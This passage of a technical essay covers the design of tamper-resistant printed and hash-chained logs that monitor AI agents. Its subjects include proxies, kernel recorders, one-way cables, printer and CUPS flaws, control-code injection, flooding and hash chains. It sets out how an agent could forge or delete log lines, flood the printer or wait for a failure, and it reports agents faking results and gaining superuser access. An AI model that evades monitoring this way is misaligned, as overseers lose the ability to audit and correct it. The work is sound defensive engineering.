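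The proxy captures everything the model requests only if the harness can't reach the model any other way. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues ensured this by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded.

The proxy's record of results is less trustworthy than its record of requests. In the July 2026 incident, a proxy would have received the same false results that the agents put in their transcripts.

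A recorder in the operating system logs system calls, the requests that programs make to it to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded these calls because a transcript treats a whole script as one action. In one run, the transcript showed a single piece of code that looked up seven publications. The system calls showed that this code had connected to the same online database 35 times.

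Bühler and colleagues also instructed an agent to run a malicious script during an ordinary task. The agent ran the script in 18 of 25 attempts, and AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those. It raised none in the 32 runs without malicious behaviour.

All four misses involved a script that changed a project's settings so that its code could later be sent to an attacker. AgentSpy's rules permitted any change inside the agent's workspace, so they didn't flag this one. A fuller record of system calls would have included the change, but a person or a better rule would still have had to recognise it as harmful.

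Monitoring did not measurably slow the agent, although ten runs per condition could have revealed only a large effect.

System calls are hard to interpret on their own. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling what agents do, notes that the operating system can record a program connecting to an address but not that the program is sending an email, and that it can't read encrypted messages without extra tools. The specification still rates the operating system as the hardest of its monitoring points to bypass, because a program has to use system calls to do anything outside its own memory.

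Coverage also depends on how the monitor is set up. Pirch and colleagues' monitor attached to only one process by default, so they had to extend it to follow every process the agent started and any containers it used.

The larger weakness is that this kind of recorder is reliable only if the kernel, the core of the operating system, has not been compromised. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes another such recorder, assumes that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on the sandbox. A container shares the host machine's kernel, so a recorder in that kernel is outside the sandbox, but a virtual machine has its own kernel, so a recorder there is inside the sandbox with the agent.

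AgentSpy works inside a virtual machine and copies its records out after the run. An agent that gained superuser access to that machine could change the records before they were copied. Two agents gained superuser access in July 2026, so system-call records need to leave the machine as they are made.

A gateway is useful for recording actions that affect people outside the company. A mail gateway handles the message itself, so it can record the recipient and a fingerprint of each attachment. A general network recorder can usually record only network addresses and traffic volumes, because most traffic is encrypted.

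The AARM specification also describes a gateway for tool calls. It can record each call and its arguments in full, but it misses shell commands, local file access and connections that bypass the gateway. None of these gateways would have recorded the deletion of the March backups, because it happened entirely on the server.

Combining records from different recorders makes each easier to interpret. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that matches the messages between an agent and its model with the resulting system calls, so an investigator can see which reply from the model led to which deletion. But the system collects both kinds of record through the same kernel, so an agent that controlled the kernel could falsify both. Falsifying both would be harder if the recorders were on separate machines.

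### Which recorder should feed the printer

If a site can connect only one recorder to a printer, the proxy between harness and model is the best choice. It records commands that a person can read, whereas system calls need more interpretation. It can run on a machine that the agent's commands never reach, and it receives each command before the harness does, so it can send the line to the printer before the command runs.

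The proxy alone would have printed only `./tidy.sh` if the script already existed. A site that can afford a second source should add a small selection from the operating system: each program that starts, with its arguments, and its exit code when it finishes. Marking each line with its source would keep the two accounts separate:

```
14:02:09  proxy   asked:    ./tidy.sh
14:02:10  kernel  started:  rm -r /srv/backups/march
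14:02:11  kernel  finished: rm, exit code 0
```

Printing matters most for the kernel lines, because an agent that takes over the server could alter any copy still there. Kernel lines logged after the takeover are unreliable, but the proxy's record of requests remains reliable as long as the proxy is secure. If the kernel lines stop while the proxy lines continue, that is a reason to investigate the server.

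Gateway logs benefit less from printing because they are already on another machine. A site may still want a permanent paper record of actions with serious outside consequences, such as payments or emails containing customer records.

The harness's own transcript should not be the printer's only source. It is still worth keeping as a file, along with complete digital copies of the other records, so that a program can compare them. Dai and colleagues found omissions and forgeries by having a program compare the text of two accounts, which a person with two stacks of paper would have to do by eye.

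## The connection to the printer, from a single cable to a network

The lines from the proxy and the kernel still have to reach the printer. If the connection carries data in both directions, an agent may be able to read from the printer or change how it works. If several computers share the connection, any of them may be able to print lines that look like log entries.

The table lists five ways to connect a printer, from least to most exposed. It leaves out the simplest kind of flooding, because an agent can swamp a printer on any of these connections by running thousands of commands for the recorder to log.

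| Connection | What can travel back | Who else can print | What an agent would have to control to stop or imitate the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial cable with only the transmit wire | Nothing | Nobody | The computer at the sending end |
| Data diode | Nothing | Any computer that can reach the diode's sending side | The sending computer, or another computer on the same side to imitate it |
| USB or parallel cable | Printer status and, on many USB printers, settings and stored files | Nobody, unless the computer shares the printer | The computer at the other end, possibly only once |
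| Print server | The state of the queue and error messages | Every account and computer from which the server accepts jobs | Any of those accounts to imitate the log, and usually the server to stop it |
| Printer on the office network | Everything a USB printer sends, plus its web page | Any computer that can reach the printer | Any computer that can reach the printer |

### One-way cables and data diodes

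A serial cable sends bits one at a time, with a separate wire for each direction. If a site connects only the sender's transmit wire and the ground wire, the cable cannot carry data back, whatever software runs at either end. An agent that took over the sending computer couldn't find out what was already on the paper or even whether the printer was switched on.

The cable Leyland had in mind for a logging computer was slightly less strict because it kept hardware flow control, in which the receiving device uses another wire to signal the sender to wait. Without that wire, a printer that falls behind loses characters once its memory is full.

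A dedicated cable also keeps the log private. Leyland pointed out that tapping such a cable from a remote machine is much harder than listening to a local network. Few current computers have a serial port, so most sites would need a USB adapter. The adapter and the computer exchange data in both directions, but the printer can't send anything back because the serial cable has no wire to carry it.

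A data diode is a purpose-built one-way link that works at network speeds. It usually consists of two boxes joined by an optical fibre, with a light source only in the sending box and a light sensor only in the receiving one. Power station operators, for instance, use them to send readings out of a control network without letting anything in.

Most network protocols require replies, so a diode needs software on the sending side to supply them and software on the receiving side to reassemble the data. The receiver cannot request a lost message again, so the sender may transmit everything more than once. For a single printer, a serial cable gives the same protection with far fewer parts. A diode makes more sense when the link also feeds a large digital archive. If the diode's sending side is an ordinary network port, any computer on that network can send it false lines, so the recorder should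 have its own cable to the diode.

### USB and parallel cables

The old parallel cable has several wires that carry signals from the printer back to the computer, including one that signals when the paper has run out. USB carries any kind of data in both directions, which matters more because most USB printers are computers themselves. A typical office printer has a processor, memory, firmware (the built-in software that runs it) and interpreters for one or more printer languages. One of these languages, PostScript, describes pages and is a full programming language. Another, Printer Job Language (PJL), can change a printer's settings and, on some models, read and write its files.

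In *SoK: Exploiting Network Printers*, Müller, Mladenov and Somorovsky (2017) tested 20 office printers donated by university departments. They installed the latest firmware where they could, and still found every printer vulnerable to at least one attack. They concentrated on network printing, but most of the attacks also work over a local cable because the attacks use the printer's languages, which are the same however a job arrives.

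Some of these attacks would be serious for a log. A single job could make 14 of the printers accept later jobs without printing them, and a job could also add content to every later page on 14 printers. The researchers could also replace words in later documents, though this worked reliably only on documents that were mostly text, such as logs. The changes lasted until somebody restarted the printer.

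An agent that controlled the sending computer for one minute could therefore falsify lines printed the next day, even if the site had locked it out by then. These particular changes affected only jobs in PostScript, a format that many print systems convert text into before sending it. A printer that accepts only plain text and a few dozen control codes is much harder to subvert.

The donated printers were not new even in 2017, so the proportions may not apply to current models. But some of the weaknesses come from the design of the languages. heise online's *HP laser printers enable code smuggling through Postscript security leak* (2025) reported three flaws, one of them critical, in about 120 series of HP printers, which include hundreds of models.

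### Print servers

A print server accepts jobs from other computers, holds them in a queue and passes them to the printer, so several recorders can share one printer. But anyone allowed to use the printer can print fake log entries, and an administrator of the server can delete genuine lines while they wait in the queue.

Many Linux systems manage their print queues with a program called CUPS. In April, Coopersmith (2026) passed on details of two serious CUPS flaws in *Multiple CVEs disclosed in CUPS*. One let an anonymous print job sent over the network run code on the server, but only if an administrator had deliberately shared a PostScript queue. The other worked with the standard settings and let an ordinary account on the same machine write files with superuser rights.

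The second flaw is more worrying for a printed log. If a site had installed CUPS on the agent's server to print the agent's log, the agent could have used CUPS to get the administrator rights that printing was supposed to guard against. The one-line syslog recipe avoids this because it writes directly to the printer's port without queue software.

Dohnal (2026), in *cups: 8 various moderate vulnerabilities*, announced a version that fixed these two flaws and six others. In October, a Russian-language news item, OpenNET's *Опасные уязвимости в Apache httpd…* (2026), reported that a later version fixed 14 more, and that the developers withheld details of the most serious ones until Linux distributors had time to act. One of the 14 let a malicious printer run code on a computer that contacted it, so an agent that had taken over the printer could have used this flaw to reach the server.

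GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists a flaw from November 2025 that let one very slow client hold up the whole print service, which could stop the log.

AI agents have already broken into print servers on a large scale. Universities, companies and governments use a program called PaperCut to manage their printers. In August 2026, its maker warned that attackers were exploiting two flaws in it. Greig (2026) reported in *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* that the first patch did not fully fix them. GreyNoise, a security company, found that one attacker had used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 PaperCut servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex harness.

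According to SC Media, the attacker compromised the first real victim less than four hours after starting work in an empty workspace. PaperCut released fully tested fixes on 10 September, according to The Hacker News' *PaperCut Replaces Emergency Patches With Fixes for Two Actively Exploited Flaws* (2026). *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) lists truncated or missing log files on the server among the signs of a break-in.

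The campaign shows that agents can attack a print server quickly, using a model that anyone can download. It is not evidence that a company's own agent would do so to hide its mistakes, because these agents were carrying out a criminal's plan.

### Printers on the office network

A printer on the office network has the same interpreters as a USB printer, but many more computers can reach them. It usually has a web settings page, several services that accept jobs, and saved passwords for the mail or file servers it sends scans to. One of the most common services processes whatever it receives without checking who sent it. An agent that can reach that service can print false entries or hide real ones among other output. Müller and colleagues also showed that one PJL command can take a printer offline and show a paper jam message on its display until someone presses a button.

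Printer makers' default passwords often give little protection. Rapid7's *Multiple Brother Devices* (2025) described eight flaws that together affected 748 models from five makers, 689 of them Brother's. On 695 models, anyone who knows the serial number can work out the factory-set administrator password, and the printer sends its serial number to any computer that requests it. Brother told Rapid7 that new firmware could not fully fix this, so owners have to change the password themselves. Another flaw lets anyone on the network repeatedly crash 208 of the models, which would be enough to stop a log.

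Two more of the flaws let an outsider make the printer open connections to other machines. If a sandbox blocks an agent from everything except the log printer, and the printer is also on the office network, the agent could use the printer to contact machines that the sandbox was supposed to keep out of reach. Another flaw reveals the printer's saved passwords for outside services to anyone who has the administrator password, which could give an agent access to those services too.

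A networked printer can also leak the log, which may contain customer names, file names and passwords that the agent typed in commands. Müller and colleagues could make 13 of their 20 printers store copies of later print jobs for an attacker to collect, and an agent could collect its own log in the same way.

Other recent flaws allow a complete takeover of the printer. In January 2026, JVN's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Canon Small Office Multifunction Printers and Laser Printers* (2026) listed seven flaws, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that might let a remote attacker run code on the printer or crash it. Canon's *Potential Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities in Laser Printers and Small Office Multifunctional Printers* (2026) named 33 affected models in one region. Canon advised customers to update the firmware and to put the printer behind a firewall or router with a private address. The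 firewall keeps out attackers on the internet but not an agent working on a company server, which is already behind it.

Printer updates aren't always available. Nagoya University's *Security Information for EPSON Printers* (2025) warned staff that attackers could run code through the settings page of Epson printers and that some models might never get a fix.

Finding such flaws has also become easier. *Never gonna print you up!* (Dixken, 2026) describes a week spent attacking a Prusa 3D printer using the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 and a fuzzer, a program that feeds a device malformed input until something breaks. Dixken had little experience with firmware but found about 23 defects and ran code on the printer's main controller over the network. Prusa has since fixed the defects. Office printers have different firmware, but there is no obvious reason the same method would not work on them.

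### Log lines sent over a network

Even if the printer has a dedicated cable, the log may cross a network to reach the computer that the printer is attached to. Syslog traditionally sends it over UDP, which carries each message as a separate packet and expects no reply. *A Security Analysis of System Event Logging with Syslog* (Nawyn, 2003) describes the weaknesses of this method. Anyone who can watch the traffic can read the messages, and the receiver cannot tell whether somebody changed one on the way. The receiver also cannot verify the sender, so another machine can forge entries in the server's name or flood the receiver until it drops real ones.

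In 1996, the administrators on Bugtraq argued about whether a logging computer needed to reply to the machines sending it messages. Howland (1996) suggested logging to a computer on the local network with its transmit wire cut, so that nobody would know it was there. DevilBunny (1996) objected that the sender could not check whether a message had arrived intact or whether the logger had saved it in time. Cable (1996) answered with a capture of ordinary syslog traffic in which the receiving machine sent no response.

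Cable was right that cutting the wire removed no function from syslog as people then used it. But DevilBunny's objection also applies to ordinary syslog. If the network drops the packet that reports the deletion of the March backups, nothing on the server or at the printer shows that a line is missing.

The machine that collects the logs can also be hidden from intruders. The Honeynet Project studied intruders by letting them break into decoy computers. Nawyn described how the project sent the decoys' logs to an unused network address while a hidden machine listened for them. An intruder could see that a decoy was sending logs but not where they ended up.

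Newer syslog programs can use TCP, which acknowledges data and resends whatever gets lost. They can also encrypt the connection and check the sender's identity, which prevents most of the forgery and eavesdropping that Nawyn described. These protections don't help once an agent has taken over the server, because the agent then has the server's credentials too. An acknowledgement also shows only that the next computer received the data, not that a printer printed it.

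A one-way link has no return path, so the receiver cannot acknowledge messages. The site can still encrypt and authenticate them if it gives both ends the keys beforehand.

### Control codes and sequence numbers

A one-way link stops data from coming back from the printer, but harmful data can still reach it. Printers treat some characters as commands, such as codes that start a new line or eject the page. On many dot-matrix printers, other codes cancel the line still in memory or make the printer ignore everything until it receives a further code. Some printers can also feed paper backwards, which Leyland thought should rule them out as log printers.

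An agent can put such characters into the log without taking over any computer. The log includes the agent's commands, and on Unix even a file name can contain control codes. Suppose the agent runs one command that displays some text, and the text includes a line break followed by what looks like a log entry. A printer that receives the line unchanged would print this:

```
14:02:09  proxy  asked:  echo "done
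14:02:10  proxy  asked:  ls"
```

A reader might well conclude that the agent had run `ls`. An agent could produce the same effect by accident, because commands often run over several lines. The program that prepares lines for the printer should therefore let through only ordinary letters, digits, punctuation and spaces, and replace everything else with a visible code:

```
P004417  14:02:09  proxy  asked:  echo "done\n14:02:10  proxy  asked:  ls"
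```

The `\n` stands for the line break. The program also has to double any backslash already in the text, or a reader couldn't tell a replaced character from one the agent typed. File names in Arabic or Chinese turn into strings of codes, so the digital copy should keep the full text.

A printer continues a long line on the next row, so an agent could pad a command with spaces until a false entry began at the left margin. The program can prevent this by breaking long lines itself and starting each continuation with a mark that no real entry has.

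Faulty filtering can also endanger the computer that runs the queue. According to OpenPrinting, which maintains CUPS, anonymous jobs could run code because the CUPS scheduler did not filter control characters from the options sent with a job.

The `P004417` at the start of the line is a sequence number, which the recorder increases by one for each line it sends. If the paper goes from 4416 to 4418, a line was lost between the recorder and the page. If 4417 appears twice, one of the lines may have come from somewhere other than the recorder. The recorder must number each line before sending it, because a computer further along could number only the lines that reached it.

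Sequence numbers do not reveal a lost line until a later one arrives, so a log that stops looks the same as the log of an idle agent. An agent that controls the numbering program can also give false lines correct numbers.

### The least exposed workable design

To print lines from both the proxy and the agent's server, a site can put a small computer with no network connection next to a plain dot-matrix printer. One serial cable comes from the proxy's machine and another from the server, each with only its transmit wire and ground connected. The small computer replaces control codes, labels each line by the cable it arrived on, and prints it. It can also keep a copy on disk, much as der Mouse's wiring allowed in 1996.

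If an agent took over the server, it could forge kernel lines but not proxy lines, because the small computer would label anything from the server's cable as coming from the server. It also could not send control codes to the printer, because the filter is at the other end of that cable. It could still flood the small computer with kernel lines, so its program should take lines from the two cables in turn.

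More can go wrong with this arrangement than with a printer alone, which was Leyland's complaint about logging computers. But the program can be short, and nobody can reach it over a network. A site that prints only the proxy's lines can omit the small computer and filter them on the proxy's machine.

The main drawback of a one-way cable is that it cannot carry a signal back when the printer runs out of paper. The small computer can detect an empty printer and sound a buzzer, but it cannot signal the harness to pause the agent. Leyland's flow-control wire would let the sending machine detect that the printer had stopped. But an agent that had taken over that machine would also detect this, and could wait for such a moment to act.

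If the paper ran out at 13:50, the proxy would still send line 4417 at 14:02, and the agent would delete the March backups. The record of the deletion would stay in the small computer's memory until somebody heard the buzzer and loaded more paper, and a power cut before then could erase it.

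## How soon and how much a printer can record

Even on a working printer, every line exists as data before it is printed, whether in the recorder's memory, in a file, on the cable or in the print queue. An empty printer can leave it unprinted for hours. Until the line is printed, a command or a power cut may still erase it. *SP 800-53*, the catalogue of security measures from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes the same limit for write-once storage, which does not protect a record before it enters the log.

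### The delay before a line reaches the paper

An idle printer can record the proxy's line about `./tidy.sh` in about a quarter of a second. The line has 43 characters, including its sequence number, and a serial cable running at 9,600 bits a second carries it in about 45 milliseconds. A small dot-matrix printer such as Epson's *LX-350 Impact Dot Matrix Printer*, which costs $275, prints up to 347 characters a second, so it needs another 125 milliseconds. It then takes 88 milliseconds to advance the paper by one line, according to the retailer Deploy Depot.

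A line takes much longer to reach paper when the printer is busy. The LX-350 has 128 kilobytes of memory for incoming text, enough for more than six minutes of printing at top speed. The computer may treat text in this memory as already printed, but switching the printer off would erase it.

The delay matters most for kernel lines, because an agent that takes over its server can delete them before the server sends them through the cable.

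*Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an intruder could use this first interval, between an event and its protected entry, to remove the evidence of the break-in. Earlier designs for protected logs had assumed that the event and the entry were simultaneous.

Mishra and Sekar's *Sealing the Window* measured how long log entries took to reach the disk. With auditd, the standard Linux program for recording system calls, and a similar tool, the delay was between 1 and 10 seconds under heavy load. A newer recorder, eAudit, took about 100 milliseconds under heavy load but close to 10 seconds on average when the machine was nearly idle, because idle processor cores held their last entries without sending them on. Mishra and Sekar's own version sent entries to another computer in under 10 milliseconds.

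Even that may be too slow to stop an intruder. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* that a simple attack needed about 5 milliseconds to tamper with a log, while HardLog, a separate logging device, could take up to 15 milliseconds to secure an entry.

### Holding each action until its line is printed

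The gap disappears if the computer secures each entry before it lets the event happen. Gandhi and colleagues' OmniLog system does this for every system call, and it slowed a range of ordinary programs by only 3.2% to 3.6% on average. It is fast because it doesn't wait for disks or networks, which the team judged too slow, but puts each entry in a protected area of memory and copies it to a drive later.

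A printer is far too slow to record every system call a busy program makes. In one test, such a program made more than 66,000 calls a second on each processor core. At 1,000 lines a minute and one line per call, printing one second of calls from a single core would take over an hour.

Agents issue commands much less often than programs make system calls, so a site could hold each command, rather than each system call, until the printer has recorded it. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls that 43 developers' coding agents made during everyday work. The average request took 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls, or one call every 24 seconds. Waiting for an idle LX-350 to print an 80-character line before each call would add about four seconds, or less than 2%, to such a request.

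Waiting for a digital entry delays the agent even less. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured about 50 microseconds to add an entry to a log in memory and 6 milliseconds to add one to a database, while a typical round of the agent's work took between 4.6 and 29.2 seconds.

The proxy is the natural place to hold commands, because the harness cannot run a command it hasn't received. When the model requests `./tidy.sh`, the proxy sends a line recording the request to the printer, waits for confirmation, and only then passes the request to the harness. The paper will include some requests that the harness later refused, so each line should use "asked" rather than "ran".

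The same method would not work for kernel lines. A script that starts a thousand small programs normally finishes in a second or two, but it would take nearly seven minutes if each program had to wait for its own line to print. Agents that share a printer would also have to wait for one another's lines.

It is difficult to confirm that a line has been printed. A printer's signal that it is ready for more text usually means that the last text is in its memory, and an LX-350 could take minutes to put that text on paper. A site would need a printer that reports finished lines or one that works without a buffer. Neither would detect a creased ribbon that leaves the paper blank. A camera that reads each line back would, but it would add another computer that can fail.

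A one-way link cannot carry confirmation that a line has printed. The proxy could wait a second after sending each line, which is normally long enough for an idle printer to finish, but it would continue even if the printer had jammed. A better compromise is a separate wire that carries only an on/off signal from the small computer beside the printer to the proxy's machine. The agent's server would have no connection to this wire. An agent that took over the proxy could see when printing had stopped, but it would already be able to falsify the lines the proxy sends.

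For most agents, the printed page would be the same whether or not each command waited for its line to print. In the March case, the request would have been on paper a quarter of a second after the model made it, and deleting the backups would not have affected the printout. Holding commands is more useful when the printer has stopped or has a backlog, or when the command itself might disable the logging. It is worth the trouble for an agent that has administrator rights or can make payments, but probably not for one that edits files in a sandbox.

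### How many printers a group of agents would need

The amount of paper depends mostly on whether a site prints whole transcripts or only a line for each action.

Zhu and colleagues' figures give a rough rate for whole transcripts. The text an agent worked from grew on average by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens (pieces of text about four characters long in English) between one model reply and the next, and a request took 8.8 replies. Over 4.3 minutes, that is roughly 240 characters a second, including the output of the agent's tools.

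Suppose an agent works at that rate all day, every line has its full 132 characters, and a page has 60 lines. The calculation for 1,200 such agents, about as many as found the message board in July 2026, is then:

```
240 characters x 60 seconds / 132 characters   = 109 lines a minute
109 lines x 1,440 minutes / 60 lines           = about 2,600 pages a day
1,200 agents x 109 lines / 1,000 lines         = 131 printers
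```

Few agents work around the clock, which makes the estimate too high, but real transcripts contain many short lines, which have the opposite effect.

Printing one line per tool call uses far less paper. An agent that makes a call every ten seconds, more than twice the average rate in Zhu and colleagues' data, fills 144 pages a day. Also printing the two kernel lines for each call triples that.

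The table compares these options. Its last column uses a limit of 240,000 pages a month, which Printronix's *Line Matrix Printers P8000/P8000Plus* (2025) gives for a 1,000-line model.

| What the site prints | Pages a day per agent | Printers for 1,200 agents at 1,000 lines a minute | Printers needed to stay within the monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | About 2,600 | 131 | 393 |
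| One line per tool call | 144 | 8 | 22 |
| One proxy line and two kernel lines per call | 432 | 22 | 65 |

A printer running constantly at 1,000 lines a minute would produce 720,000 pages in 30 days, three times the maker's monthly limit. The advertised speed applies only to capital letters in the fastest draft mode. It drops to 856 lines a minute with lower-case letters and to 600 in the mode meant for ordinary data. At 600 lines a minute, printing the whole transcripts would take 219 printers even without the monthly limit.

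The reseller Argecy's *Printronix P8000 Cartridge Shuttle Matrix Printer* lists 1,000-line models at about $9,100 to $10,000. The 393 printers would cost between $3.6 million and $3.9 million, excluding paper.

Cheap printers can also barely keep up with whole transcripts. The LX-350 fits about 80 characters on a line at normal size, so a single agent would send it 180 lines a minute. It could print at most 188 in its fastest mode and about 150 in ordinary draft. The ribbon would last under five hours, and the printer would reach its rated life of 20 million lines in 11 weeks. Epson's *FX-2190II Impact Dot Matrix Printer*, a wider model at about $600, prints up to 738 characters a second, enough for three agents at most. If it printed one line per tool call, however, an LX-350 could record one agent for more than six years.

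A single line can't hold much, however. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one hash-chained log used 512 bytes per event, which would fill nearly four printed lines. An agent can also write a whole file with one command, and a 50,000-character command would take about 380 lines to print. Printing only the first line would let the agent put the harmful part later in the command. The recorder could print the beginning and a fingerprint of the rest.

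Printing only a few kinds of event can also miss most of an attack. Gandhi and colleagues compared 164 known attacks on the Linux kernel with seven sets of rules for choosing which system calls to log. The best set covered only 15.4% of an attack's calls on average, and five of the seven recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks. A printout of program starts and exit codes would show that the attacking program had run, but very little of what it did.

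### Losing entries under heavy load

When events come faster than a recorder can handle them, it has to slow the work down or lose entries. Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024), in *eAudit*, found both outcomes among Linux recorders. Auditd lost nothing but made two test programs run about five and eight times slower. Another recorder let the programs run at full speed but lost about two thirds of the file operations that the researchers counted. Their own recorder, eAudit, kept up with much heavier loads and had an overhead of 4.5% in the same tests.

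In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) found that other recorders lost 31% to 98% of entries under heavy load, while their own lost almost none. Better software can evidently handle more load before a site has to either slow the work or lose entries. A printer has a fixed top speed, so a site that prints its log reaches that point sooner.

Agents' own logs can lose entries at much lower loads. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a file that recorded each approval and action of an agent. The file lost no entries with one program writing to it, 9.66% with two writing at the same time, and 31.32% with eight. Making each program wait its turn and force its entry onto the disk ended the losses, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long.

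A printout of the file would have had the same gaps, though sequence numbers from each recorder would at least reveal them. Damaged lines are a different fault, and Jing found that the program that reads the file silently skipped them unless a separate check counted them.

An agent can also create the heavy load itself. A script that starts 2,500 small programs within a few seconds produces 5,000 kernel lines. Printronix's 500-line model prints 300 lines a minute in its ordinary mode, so printing them all would take nearly 17 minutes. If the script's final command deleted the March backups at 14:02, the printer would not print that command's line until 14:19. Until then, the line would be in the small computer's memory.

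Ordinary work can also cause such a burst, since compiling a large program can start thousands of other programs. This makes deliberate flooding hard to recognise, and Sekar and colleagues warn that intruders may generate heavy but harmless-looking work to hide their actions.

The small computer can reduce the damage by printing proxy lines ahead of any waiting kernel lines. eAudit similarly prioritizes the most important system calls, which cut their delay by a further factor of about 100. The lines would print out of order, but a reader could restore the order from their times and sequence numbers. The computer could also replace identical lines with a count, although an agent could avoid this by changing a character each time.

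*AU-5 Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, in NIST's catalogue, includes an optional measure for the same problem, in which a system delays or rejects network traffic when the volume exceeds what the log can store. A proxy could likewise pass commands on more slowly when the print queue grows, but this would not affect a script that was already running.

### Jams, empty trays and stopping the agent

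Printers that run constantly need frequent refills and repairs. A box of 2,500 sheets would last one agent less than a day if the printer recorded whole transcripts, or about 17 days if it printed one line per tool call. Printronix gives an average of 10,000 hours between failures for a printer that runs a quarter of the time. At that rate, one of 131 printers would break down about every three days, and probably more often because these printers would run all the time. Jams and empty trays would presumably cause further interruptions.

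Software can keep unprinted lines until somebody fixes the printer. EventSentry's *Parallel Printer* describes a feature that prints Windows log entries and can be set to hold between 256 and 32,768 of them while the printer is offline. At one line every ten seconds, the smallest setting covers 43 minutes and the largest nearly four days. These waiting entries are still on the computer that an attacker has broken into, so the manual's claim that an attacker who clears the log files causes no loss of information does not account for them.

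A fast alert is therefore more useful than a large buffer. Printronix sells management software that sends an email or text message when a printer stops or somebody unplugs it. But the software only works if the printer is on a network, and it can restart the printer remotely and capture the text sent to it. A buzzer on the small computer avoids the risk of that remote access, if somebody is near enough to hear it. Printing a line every minute, even when the agent is idle, would also help readers distinguish a stopped log from a quiet one, and would use only 24 pages a day.

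The site must also decide whether the agent should keep working while the printer is stopped. NIST's control AU-5, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an organisation to alert chosen people within a set time when logging fails, and to take any further steps it has decided on. According to NIST's comment in Open Security Architecture, an organisation may decide to take no further steps. A stricter option shuts down the system, or limits what it can do, unless another way to log is available. NIST allows that backup log to be less complete than the main one.

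A digital copy on the small computer would satisfy that exception and is enough for an agent confined to a sandbox. But it is a poor substitute if the site's operators bought the printer because they did not trust digital copies. A second LX-350 would be a better backup, and it costs less than most interruptions.

The main argument for stopping the agent when the printer fails is that it could otherwise act without a paper record, and it could wait for a failure or cause one by flooding the queue. The main objection is that anyone who can jam the printer can then halt the company's work. Stopping can also do damage if the agent is halfway through moving data between disks. Holding new commands at the proxy limits this damage because the current command can finish. An agent that keeps a hospital's booking system running should probably continue with an alert and a digital log, while one only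 tidying a server can wait until printing resumes.

If the proxy had held commands while the printer was out of paper, `./tidy.sh` would not have run at 14:02. Once someone loaded more paper, though, the proxy would have printed the line and let the script delete the backups, unless that person had read the request while loading the paper and recognised the danger.

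## Printing a fingerprint of a digital log

A site can save most of the paper by keeping the full log on disk and printing only a short code computed from it. Anyone with both the file and the printout can later recompute the code and check whether it matches. Printing one code a minute takes 24 sixty-line pages a day, no matter how many agents the log covers. Printing whole transcripts would take about 2,600 pages a day for each agent.

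The code comes from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a code of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. From the three letters `abc` it produces this:

```
ba7816bf8f01cfea414140de5dae2223b00361a396177a9cb410ff61f20015ad
```

The same input always gives the same code. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) relies on functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same code. With such a function, an agent cannot write a false log that matches a code already on paper, or prepare two different logs with the same code and swap them later.

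### A chain of three entries

A hash chain gives each entry a code that also depends on every entry before it. If `m_i` is entry number i, `H` is the hash function and `||` means joining two pieces of data end to end, the code for that entry is:

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || m_i)
```

The chain needs a fixed starting value, `h_0`. The sample log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) simply uses the word GENESIS. Here is a chained version of the March log, with made-up codes of four characters instead of 64:

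```
1  14:01:40  ran: ls /srv/backups            7c1e
2  14:02:11  ran: rm -r /srv/backups/march   b940
3  14:02:30  ran: df -h                      2f6a
```

Suppose the agent later changes `rm -r` to `ls` in the second entry. Anyone who recomputes the chain now gets 51d3 for that entry, but the file still has b940. If the agent corrects that code too, the third entry no longer fits, because its code came from b940. So the agent recomputes the third code as well, and the chain is consistent again:

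```
1  14:01:40  ran: ls /srv/backups            7c1e
2  14:02:11  ran: ls /srv/backups/march      51d3
3  14:02:30  ran: df -h                      e807
```

The hash function is public and needs no password, so an agent that can write to the whole file can do this for any number of entries. Cutting off the end is even easier. If the agent deletes entries 2 and 3, the first entry still verifies, and the file looks like a log that stopped at 14:01:40. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge both weaknesses in the log of their tool for screening genome-editing plans. Their remedy is to keep the latest code and the number of entries somewhere else. The tool can send both out, but it doesn't come with an outside place to store them.

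A printer can be that outside store. At 14:03 the recorder would print this:

```
14:03  3 entries  2f6a
```

The rewritten file has the code e807 at its third entry and the shortened file has no third entry, so neither matches the printout. The log will have grown by the time anyone checks it, so the checker uses the entry count to find where in the file the code belongs.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their flight recorder by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the last event, which had no later event to check it against. It exposed none of the ten forks, in which somebody writes a second version of the log that branches off from the first. Checking against codes already published elsewhere exposed all ten. The edits evidently left the later codes unchanged, since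 a chain alone cannot expose an edit by somebody who recomputes them. Nine out of ten therefore overstates how well the chain would expose edits by an agent that controls the file.

A log can also lose its latest entries by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or refuses each of an agent's tool calls and adds its decision to a chain before answering. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks, no returned decision was missing from the chain. Shaw then let the service answer before its entry had reached the disk. Database crashes in five runs erased the entries for seven decisions that the service had already returned, and every chain still passed verification.

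A code printed once a minute would probably have missed those losses too, because such a crash destroys less than a second of entries, and the last code printed before it would rarely have covered them. Shaw found the losses by comparing the chain with a separate record of every request, which is the second-writer method.

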